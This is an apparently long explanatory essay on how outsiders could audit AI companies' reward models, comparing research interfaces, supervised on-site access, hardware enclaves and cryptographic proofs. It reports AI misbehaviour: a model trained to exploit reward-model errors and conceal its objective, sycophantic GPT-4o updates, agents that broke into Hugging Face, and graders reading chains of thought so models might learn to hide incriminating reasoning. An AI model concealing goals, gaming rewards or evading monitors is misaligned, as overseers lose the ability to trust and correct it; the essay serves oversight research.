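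The most substantial offer is an assessment limited to named questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state exactly which claim a test is meant to support. A precise claim is easier to refute than a general assurance, and an assessor testing one claim needs to see fewer secrets. But the playbook deals with claims about capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between models, and a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. An audit of a reward model would mostly fall under that open question.

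OpenAI's September 2026 principles define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument built from such claims. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants assessors to ask, among other things, whether its training methods reward deception, reward hacking (gaming by the model itself) or circumventing restrictions. Assessors probably could not answer that well without examining the graders.

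The first assessments, which OpenAI announced in November, may test this. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims, the first of which is "Training did not incentivize subversion". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what Apollo will get for the first stage: selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Reward models and rubrics are not on the list, though some of the material might reveal what they reward. METR, another evaluator, will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Its access includes the model's recorded attempts at training tasks, but the description doesn't mention the graders.

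In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen. Named questions have a more basic problem for reward models, because a company can only ask about problems it already suspects, unless the assessor is free to look around. An assessor could correctly confirm that training did not reward subversion while a grader in the same run was rewarding flattery.

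Anthropic's equivalent is at an earlier stage. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, but said in the same announcement that such money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published comparable terms.

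### Rival laboratories as testers

Competitors have expertise that other outsiders lack. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety and misalignment tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. The companies gave each other access to models they had already released and relaxed some external safeguards so the tests could run.

The results were useful, and some were awkward for the company reporting them. Reasoning models generally resisted attempts to make them break their rules well, according to VentureBeat, and OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company, except o3.

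That last finding is the flattery problem. Neither company gave the other its reward models, so neither could find out whether the other's reward models had rewarded the behaviour, or why o3 had not shown it. Cross-testing is a good way to check finished models, but companies are unlikely to extend it to reward models, because a rival has the skill to understand one quickly and the strongest commercial reason to copy it.

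### Whether a company can vouch for its own training signal

A company's own report on its reward models can be credible when the news is bad. Readers had little reason to doubt OpenAI's report that one of its reward models favoured accepting the user's premise, because the finding reflected badly on the company. A reassuring report is harder to believe. If a company announced that none of its reward models favoured flattery, readers would have to trust that its staff had tested every model, chosen hard enough prompts and reported whatever they found.

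In other industries, internal auditors with some independence from management make such statements easier to trust. AI companies' published plans rarely provide for them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve companies and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal audit. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. These scores measure only what the companies wrote down, so some may do more in practice.

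OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a stricter form of self-reporting, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". If a safety case listed every grader in the run and the tests that staff had applied to each, an outsider could at least spot what was missing, but would still be relying on the company's own list and results.

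A company could let an outsider write prompts and answers to test for flattery, then run them through every grader itself and return the scores without showing anyone a rubric. Staff couldn't prepare for prompts they hadn't seen, and the outsider would learn little worth stealing. But the outsider couldn't confirm that the graders used in the test were the ones used to train the model.

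## The case for technical mediation, and how each design works

Supporters of technical mediation think better engineering can make outsiders much less dependent on the company's word about what it tested. They would let researchers use a reward model without possessing it, with software and hardware limiting what each side can see, copy or fake.

The general idea is structured access, a term that Bucknall and Trager take from a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane. A developer lets people use its AI system under restrictions, usually through a cloud service, without publishing the system itself. The arrangement has to prevent harmful uses and stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane was writing about AI systems that people use directly. Reward models raise less concern about direct misuse than those systems do, but more about copying.

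### Auditors have secrets too

Most proposals for structured access concentrate on what the company needs to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that auditors need privacy as well. They define a privacy problem as a situation in which one side needs information that the other wants to keep private. If this happens in both directions, there is a mutual privacy problem.

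An audit of a reward model can easily set the auditor's needs against the company's. The auditor needs scores, and perhaps weights and preference data, which the company wants to protect. The company needs to know that the auditor isn't secretly building a copy of the model. The obvious way to check is to watch the auditor's queries, but that would show the company the test itself.

Casper and colleagues warned that a company could fix only the cases it knew were in a test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose software recognised the official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. An AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when someone is testing its system and controls that system throughout. Test questions can also leak by accident, if they are logged and later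 end up in training data. Some companies offer not to retain queries, but an outsider has no obvious way to check whether they do. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

In the flattery test, a company that saw 500 quiz questions from mistaken users could add 500 corrections to its preference data. The reward model would then pass the test but might still favour flattery elsewhere. Secrecy matters most when the auditor wants to reuse the test. In a single audit of a reward model that the company has already frozen, the company can see the questions as long as it can't change the model afterwards.

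Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can judge the quality of a hidden test, and reply that an accreditation body could vet the evaluators. They also consider the objection that a company can help an auditor more if it knows the method, as Anthropic said after an early audit by ARC (now METR). This second objection is fairly strong for reward models, which need conversations in a particular format and may give meaningless scores to anything else. Bucknall and colleagues think companies could provide most of that help by telling auditors more about the model, even if auditors then waste some time rediscovering what the staff already know.

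The designs below differ mainly in who sees what. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on a company's private reward model, so the entries in the last two columns are drawn by analogy from the general designs.

| Design | What the company sees | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Every prompt, answer and score | Scores |
| Supervised machine on company premises | Everything the auditor does on the machine | Whatever the company loads onto it, possibly including weights and rubrics |
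| Auditor's code, run by the company | The code, the test and the results | Scores, or a few selected examples |
| Hardware enclave | Code that both sides approved, and any result they agreed to share | The same |
| Cryptographic proof | The test questions and the scores | Scores, and proof that a fixed model produced them |

### A research interface with query limits

A research interface is the closest to what Lambert asked for in 2023. The company logs each exchange and counts it against a limit.

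Bucknall and Trager recommend that such interfaces offer more than a company's ordinary API. Researchers should know which model they are using, keep access to it after the company replaces it, and be able to compare it with related models. For a reward model, this would mean a frozen version, some earlier versions, and preferably a separate score from each grader. Freezing is the most important of these because, if the scores for flattery rise in the second week of an audit, the auditor needs to know that the questions caused the change and not an update to the model.

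For the flattery test, the auditor submits the question about Sydney with each of the two answers and gets back scores of 2.0 for the compliment and 1.0 for the correction. The auditor can then test whether the gap grows if the user sounds more confident or says they are a teacher, and whether it shrinks if the mistake concerns a drug dose. These tests take minutes, and the design's main advantage is that the auditor is free to choose each one based on earlier results.

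Query limits restrict broad searches much more than focused ones. Scoring 64 flattering and 64 correcting answers per prompt, as Shapira and colleagues did, requires 25,600 scores for 200 prompts. At a limit of 5,000 scores a day, that would take just over five days, while the one-word search on a Llama-based model would take almost 26. A company could reasonably raise the limit for a particular project, but only if the auditor explained the project.

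The auditor can't use the interface to find out why the reward model favours flattery, because that requires access to the model's internals or its preference data. The company also sees the whole test, and the auditor can't verify which model is on the server.

### A supervised machine on company premises

The auditor can work with the reward model in the company's building instead of sending it questions from outside. The company loads the model and any agreed data and documents onto a machine there, and checks the auditor's notes and results before they leave the building. Universities and statistical agencies run similar secure data centres for confidential records.

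Other industries have well-tested precautions for visitors of this kind. Charnock and colleagues list document review rooms, escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically, a ban on wireless connections from visitors' devices, and logs of every file a visitor opens. They also suggest giving each visitor only the information needed for the task. The main burden is staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that AI companies may lack people who know how to run these safeguards, or may be unable to spare them. Having one staff member coordinate the audit would help.

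This design allows the fullest version of the flattery test. After running the same pairs of answers, the auditor can use the model's gradients to search for the flattering phrases it overrates most. They can then look up comparisons in which the user was wrong, see which answers the labellers chose, and read the labellers' instructions. If the instructions include "be supportive", the auditor can ask whoever wrote them what that meant.

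When an auditor works on a supervised machine, other researchers can't repeat the work, and the auditor can't return to the data six months later if someone suggests a better explanation. The company can see everything the auditor does. The machine also protects a rubric poorly, because a visitor could memorise it.

Working on site doesn't guarantee access to the training process. In 2026, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying how the company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the investigators reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, where a reward model would have been relevant.

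### The auditor's code, run by the company

The auditor can also send the company a program to run. The company first supplies a dummy reward model that accepts the same inputs and returns made-up numbers, so the auditor can find bugs without seeing the real one. Company staff read the finished program to check that it won't copy anything out, run it on the real reward model and return the results they agreed to share. Apollo's proposal for assessing training runs, as described by MINT Research, includes a simple version in which the evaluator writes grading prompts and the developer applies them and reports the scores.

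A program that tests for flattery might contain 1,000 prompts with two answers each. It would report how often the flattering answer scores higher, the average gap in scores, and the highest scores that flattering answers received. An interface can do this too. The greater benefit of a program is that it can also search the preference data. It could use a language model to find comparisons in which the user was wrong, then count how often labellers chose the answer that agreed with the user. The auditor would learn, say, that they did so 61% of the time, without any labeller's record leaving the company.

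The auditor would then want to know what those comparisons look like and whether the program classified them correctly. It might have counted novelists asking for help with a character's false beliefs as mistaken users, and nobody could tell from the number 61 alone. The company could agree to return a few records, such as the highest-scoring examples or those on which two classifiers disagreed most, and even 20 would probably reveal a mistake like this. But each new idea needs a new program and another review, so if a review takes a week, the auditor can test only about six ideas in a six-week audit.

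Bucknall and colleagues point out that when company staff have to approve the auditor's code, the company sees the test. The auditor also has no evidence that the company ran the code on the right model, or ran it at all.

### A hardware enclave

Hardware enclaves are supposed to solve both of these problems. An enclave is a protected region of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. The company can put its reward model inside and the auditor can put the test inside, without either having to give its material to the other.

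*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, which the chip uses to sign statements. Anyone can check the signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud provider that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

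The signed statement, called an attestation, identifies the software that the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The auditor compares these fingerprints with the expected ones before sending anything. A match is informative only if someone knows what the software does, so ideally anyone can rebuild it from public source code and get the same fingerprint.

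An audit of a reward model could follow the procedure that Trask and colleagues used for a language model:

1. The company and the auditor agree on the audit. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it, which gives that side the power to switch it off but no view of what is inside.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the reward model and the test, so that each side can make its code work with the other's.
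4. The company uploads the encrypted reward model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test, along with the code for running them.
5. Each side reads the other's code. Either can black out secret passages, provided those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

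In the flattery test, the auditor uploads 1,000 prompts with two answers each and gets back how often the flattering answer scored higher and by how much. The company never sees the prompts. The company could also put a rubric and the language model that applies it in the enclave, so that the auditor could test the rubric without reading it. Of the designs that let the auditor keep its test private, only this one protects a secret short enough to memorise.

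But the auditor can do only what the approved code does. If flattering answers score higher mainly on medical questions, the auditor must write another program and get it approved to find out why. The auditor can't browse the preference data for ideas, and can't read an odd-looking answer unless the approved code already releases it.

### What the enclave trials have found

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried the method with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret test. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the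 files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, in Amazon's enclaves. The enclaves had ordinary processors but no graphics chips, so the researchers had to compress the model to fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

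| | Enclave, compressed model | Graphics chip, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave was therefore about 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive than the graphics chip. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost matches an ordinary processor without the enclave.) For an audit, the delay is worse than the price. A flattery test with 2,000 answers of 300 tokens each would cost about $35 at the enclave's rate but take almost four days, compared with 50 minutes on the graphics chip. A reward model would probably be faster, because it reads finished answers instead of writing them one token at a time.

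Newer chips have removed most of the delay. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, a figure they took from Nvidia and did not measure themselves. In August 2026, Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 graphics chip. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, supplied test questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

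*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's own account (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its own run, then gave Google a confidential report. According to MINT Research, nobody published a safety score for the model. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a private test on a private model, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

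The protection was also incomplete. Some of Google's code used proprietary components that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI accepted code it could not fully inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but that is less reassuring when the cloud provider also owns the model. An auditor of a reward model should want a different company to host the enclave, or at least to verify the attestation.

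Schnabl and colleagues note that an auditor could repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers and choose which attestation to trust, but a single broken enclave could then leak both the model and the test. Commercial enclaves have vulnerabilities, and Schnabl and colleagues cite a practical attack published in 2025.

Model size is another limit. A reward model that fits on one graphics chip could probably use the same set-up as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But companies don't publish the size of their reward models, and a grader may be a full-sized language model with a rubric. The weights of the largest models take up several terabytes. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current enclaves typically can't run models that large at scale.

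Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as a bigger obstacle than computing power. Standard contracts and test code would help, and the US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that could inform voluntary standards. The flattery test would suit a standard procedure well because its code hardly changes from one reward model to another. A company could approve the code once and let auditors change the questions.

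### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor relies on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. The company first publishes a commitment to its reward model, which is a fingerprint of the weights that doesn't reveal them. If the company later changes the weights, they will no longer match the commitment. The auditor then chooses the questions, and the company calculates the scores and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights gave those scores. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

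The order of these steps matters. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing trained language models, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test sequences, so the developer sees the test but can no longer adjust the model to pass it. This is enough for a one-off audit, but it doesn't keep the test secret for reuse on next year's model. Bucknall and colleagues found the same gap in earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits.

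Proofs for large models used to be impractically slow, and they are still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tests an established method, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. The newer *zkLLMPoT* reports proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking each proof took less than half a second. The zkLLMPoT times cover only the benchmarked operations, so a complete proof might take longer.

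Reward models suit this method better than chatbots do. A chatbot runs once for every token it writes, whereas a conventional reward model runs once for each answer it scores. At 131 seconds per score, proving the scores for one flattering answer and one correction would take about four and a half minutes. A thousand pairs would take three days on one machine, which would easily fit within an audit. The one-word search would take 194 days, although a company could divide the work among many machines.

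The same 2026 paper proposes a much faster protocol. The company commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a path through the network for the auditor to check. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But each proof reveals some of the model's real weights and activations, about 3.4 megabytes including the data needed to verify them. An auditor who collected enough proofs could gradually piece together parts of a private reward model.

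A neutral third party could also hold a copy of the reward model and recalculate a sample of the scores. Graphics chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, so the two sides would have to agree on how large a difference to ignore. For the flattery test, a discrepancy in the fourth decimal place wouldn't matter when the two answers' scores differ by 1.0. Finding an intermediary that both sides trust is harder, and Bucknall and colleagues expect companies to resist giving up that much control.

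With a proof, the auditor can keep asking for new scores from the same committed model, and so can follow a lead from quiz questions to medical ones. The auditor cannot get answers about the model's activations or the preference data unless someone designs a proof for those questions in advance. The company could, for example, prove that labellers chose flattery in 61% of the relevant comparisons, but only after both sides had defined "relevant" precisely enough for a computer to apply it.

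### Exploring and confirming

Enclaves and proofs work best when the auditor already knows what to ask. An outsider who ran an approved flattery test on OpenAI's graders in an enclave would have measured flattery accurately but learned nothing about the goblins.

Auditors could combine designs to avoid this problem. They could explore an older reward model on a supervised machine, where leaks would do less damage, and turn their findings into a fixed test. Then they could run the test on the current reward model in an enclave, without showing the company the questions. This seems better than relying on any single design. The test would still miss any fault that first appeared in the current model, so auditors would also need an interface for running a reasonable number of unplanned queries on that model.

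### From the tested model to the trained one

Suppose a company proves that its reward model prefers correction to flattery on 95% of the auditor's prompts. The proof covers the weights the company committed to, but it doesn't show that those weights supplied the reward when the company trained its chatbot. The company might have used an earlier version, or added a second grader that rewarded a warm tone and outweighed the first. An enclave has the same limitation, because its attestation identifies what is running during the audit, not what ran in a data centre months before.

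To close this gap, the company would have to record a fingerprint of every grader during training, along with the rules for combining their scores, and the auditor would need some reason to believe the record. Schnabl and colleagues have built a similar link for models in use. Their system publishes a signed record of each audit, and users can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that passed. A training system could in principle check its graders the same way before accepting their scores.

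The chips described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) could also verify claims about the training itself, including that particular tests ran at regular intervals, but they are still only a proposal. *zkLLMPoT* avoids proving how a model was trained because that would take an impractical amount of computation for models of this kind. Researchers at the AViD workshop in May still listed assurance of training as a direction for future work.

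## What an auditor learns from the reward model that the finished model does not show

All of these designs require money and staff time, which makes sense only if an auditor can learn something from a reward model that tests of the finished model wouldn't reveal. The closest thing to a trial of this is a game Anthropic ran in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it.

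### The auditing game

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalising answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They generated documents that reported these errors as fact, with references to a fictional Oxford study, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal this when questioned.

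The model then exploited the other five errors too, although nothing in that later stage had rewarded doing so. It also sometimes exploited new errors that were described only in a news article in its prompt. Marks and colleagues concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

The teams knew nothing about this objective. Three of them received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample contained 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 70,000 example answers and about 10,000 of the highest-scoring answers from reinforcement learning. Only about one pretraining sequence in 10,000 came from the invented documents. The fourth team, whose members came from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its answers through an API.

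Each team had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. Two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

| Access | How the team found the objective | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and data | Found a feature linked to reward model errors, which led to the invented documents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
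| Weights and data | Catalogued strange behaviours, then found a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
| Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompted the model into mentioning reward models; keyword searches of the data turned up the documents | 6 | 10 |
| API only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

The API-only team identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues think it had too many possible explanations. For example, it couldn't rule out that someone had directly trained the model to show each habit. Looking at the training data would often have ruled this out. The team without sparse autoencoders never used the weights, so seeing the data probably helped more than seeing inside the model. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search of the data for text about AI models with worrying behaviour ranked an invented document 20th.

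The comparison is rough because there were only four teams, and they differed in size and background. The secret was also explicit in the training data, which may never be true of real training data. And the API-only team could in principle have succeeded, since anyone who asked the model about the Oxford study would get a description of all 52 errors.

No team received a reward model, and the game did not involve a real proprietary one. The reinforcement learning used a reward signal that simulated a reward model with the 47 errors. If the API-only team had been able to query that signal, it could have confirmed the chocolate error in minutes by comparing recipes with and without chocolate. But the signal ignored five of the errors, including the habit with the poems. The team would have learned that reinforcement learning had not rewarded the habit, and would still have needed the documents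 to explain it. The game is therefore good evidence for giving auditors training data, but only indirect evidence for giving them reward models.

Researchers can now repeat the exercise on an open model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, using direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. After the original game, Marks and colleagues had tested their model by asking it to complete passages about "the assistant", such as a sentence explaining its strange behaviour, and 11.4% of samples revealed the hidden objective. The same technique almost never worked on the replication once that model had learned to conceal its objective. A ready-made sparse autoencoder contained a feature that activated when the model exploited the errors, but the researchers did not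 run an auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have spotted it.

Some methods can find this kind of objective without the reward model or the training data. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words whose probabilities fine-tuning has changed. For a model trained in this way, it identified several of the hidden errors and their common theme, AI reward models. An auditor would need output probabilities for more than one version of the model, which is grey-box access to the policy.

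### Reading a reward model as a rubric

The nearest thing to a published audit of proprietary reward models is OpenAI's study of its own. The method that Sodhi and colleagues developed, called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), searches for a written rubric that would lead a language model judge to make the same choices as the reward model. It looks for the rubric that minimises

average of KL(reward model's preference, judge's preference given the rubric)

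over many prompts, each with two answers, where KL is the same measure of difference as in the earlier training formula. Suppose the reward model gives the flattering answer in the Sydney example a 73% chance of winning. A rubric that leads the judge to say 60% has a penalty of 0.04, and one that leads it to say 30% has a penalty of 0.39. The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
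2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the system measures how well its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric-writing model more likely to produce rubrics like those that matched best.
4. The system reviews what worked and rewrites the instructions for the next round.

Sodhi and colleagues used ARGO to compare the two reward models described earlier, one trained on ordinary users' preferences and the other on experts'. The rubric for the ordinary-user model ranked concrete results, such as code and lists, above accuracy and rewarded them "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also suggested that the model penalised answers that refused to guess. This helps explain why the model favoured accepting the user's premise, because questioning the premise often delays the result.

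The expert model had different preferences. Its rubric penalised invented details, long lists of options and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. Some of the difference may arise because the two groups compared different answers to different prompts. A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of web pages, preferred the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons were broken.

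An auditor could not learn most of this from a finished chatbot. If the chatbot flatters users, the auditor can measure how often, but can't tell that one reward model encouraged the flattery while another tended to discourage it.

The rubrics are only approximate. Those fitted to the ordinary-user reward model's labels had the accuracy of about 76% mentioned earlier, so they were wrong about a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. A single rubric also can't capture preferences that change with the subject. Rubrics fitted to the users' original choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, which would make it easier to describe than the choices themselves. But they don't specify whose labels they used to score the two sets of rubrics. If they used the reward model's, the rubrics fitted to it had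 an advantage.

ARGO needs only the reward model's preference on each pair, collected once, so an outside researcher could run it through a research interface without seeing the weights or any rubric the company had written. OpenAI hasn't announced that any outsider has done so.

### What outsiders have found in open reward models

Outsiders have had to practise on open reward models. In their 2025 one-word search, Christian and colleagues also tried to identify the values of fine-tuned language models from the words each model was most likely to give as an answer. They mostly got common openings such as "The" and "A", although they say a different prompt might have worked better. The reward models gave much clearer results because they score a word as an answer however unlikely a chatbot is to produce it.

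Christian and colleagues then compared the reward models with people. They took more than 7,000 things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher, and had each reward model score them as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the website's visitors, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Between two reward models it averaged 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

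Some of the differences were disturbing. The visitors ranked "Black people" at about 203rd, while the reward models' average rank was 6,591st. The visitors were volunteers and may not represent anyone else, but a gap this large is still worrying. An auditor who only chatted with the finished product might never see it, because users rarely ask a chatbot to rank groups of people against unrelated things such as gravity.

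Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such preferences. Using 54 versions of the question, they found that the contrast between Llama's preference for achievement and Gemma's for relationships was already present in the base models' word probabilities. When they trained reward models from both, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. They needed about 100,000 preference pairs to reduce it substantially. In reward models from another developer, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that developer's method preserves more of the base model. An auditor would not have found any of this by reading only the preference data.

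In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as preferences for the styles of particular language models and for answers in a particular position. They reduced the simpler biases by adjusting the models' internal values, using little labelled data, but could not reduce others this way.

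These searches need not be large. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used only 50 pairs of answers, scored by one open reward model, to identify six features that might earn undeserved reward, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. A vetted researcher could score 50 pairs well within any plausible query limit, then check the findings with a larger test.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a careful design for that larger test. It starts with pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and calculates the probability the reward model assigns to that answer being better. It then alters the prompt or the answers in ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding typing errors, an irrelevant username or Markdown formatting, and recalculates the probability. If the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, for example,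 the probability falls from 73% to 60%, but an ordinary accuracy test would miss the drop because the reward model still picks the right answer.

To check that a fall isn't due to chance, Zang and colleagues randomly flip the signs of the before-and-after differences many times and count how often the result looks as bad as the real one. They tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of alteration and report that 21 failed on general conversation. Rewording the answers with synonyms or translating them did the most damage. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code.

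### Two failures in real training

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began reversing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

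As in the earlier rubric example, changing the weights can make a flattering response receive the highest overall score even if no individual score changes. An auditor would therefore have needed every signal and its weight to predict the problem.

A decent flattery test on the finished model would probably have caught the fault without such an audit. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI's remedy was to add one that did. The reward signals were more useful for explaining what had gone wrong, and the public has only OpenAI's explanation.

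The other failure is much harder to see from outside. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models grading its training runs had been able to read the trained model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Companies monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader marks down incriminating reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway.

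OpenAI gave the AI safety organisation Redwood Research an early draft of its analysis of how it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found the mistake when it built a system to detect such grading and ran it on past training. For the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the recorded attempts at tasks.

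OpenAI argued that the mistake had done little harm. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they could read the reasoning, and a measure of how easily monitors could follow the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that measure, but it didn't rerun that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models, but described how the harm could have gone unnoticed. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader gave a worse score only in those cases, it would mark down 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure of 150 seems to be a slip). The average scores would hardly move, and OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out even an effect on 1% of scores. But in a large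 enough training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI had not published the scale of its reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive, so readers couldn't judge how likely this was.

Redwood reviewed a written analysis and did not test the grader. An auditor with query access to the grader could write thousands of pairs of transcripts, identical except that the reasoning in one admits to a dangerous goal, and compare the scores. This would test Redwood's scenario directly, at least for the kinds of admission the auditor thought to write. But the auditor would first have to learn from training records that the grader had received the reasoning to know that the test was worth running.

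Redwood Research says that OpenAI's published case would not convince a sceptic who assumed OpenAI had chosen its evidence selectively. Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI, accidentally exposing chains of thought to the reward signal in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. However, Redwood notes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring chains of thought.

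### Whether the policy learns what the reward model prefers

A company could object that a reward model's preferences matter only if they reach the product. A policy may not adopt all of them, because it also depends on the starting model and the penalty for moving away from it. When Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers with very high scores, they found ungrammatical mixtures of praise, punctuation and emoji. A normal chatbot would almost never write such an answer, so training would have little chance to reinforce it. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how the preferences they found would interact with the rest of training. Sodhi and colleagues also don't know whether removing a bias from a recovered rubric and then training on the edited version would reliably produce a better policy.

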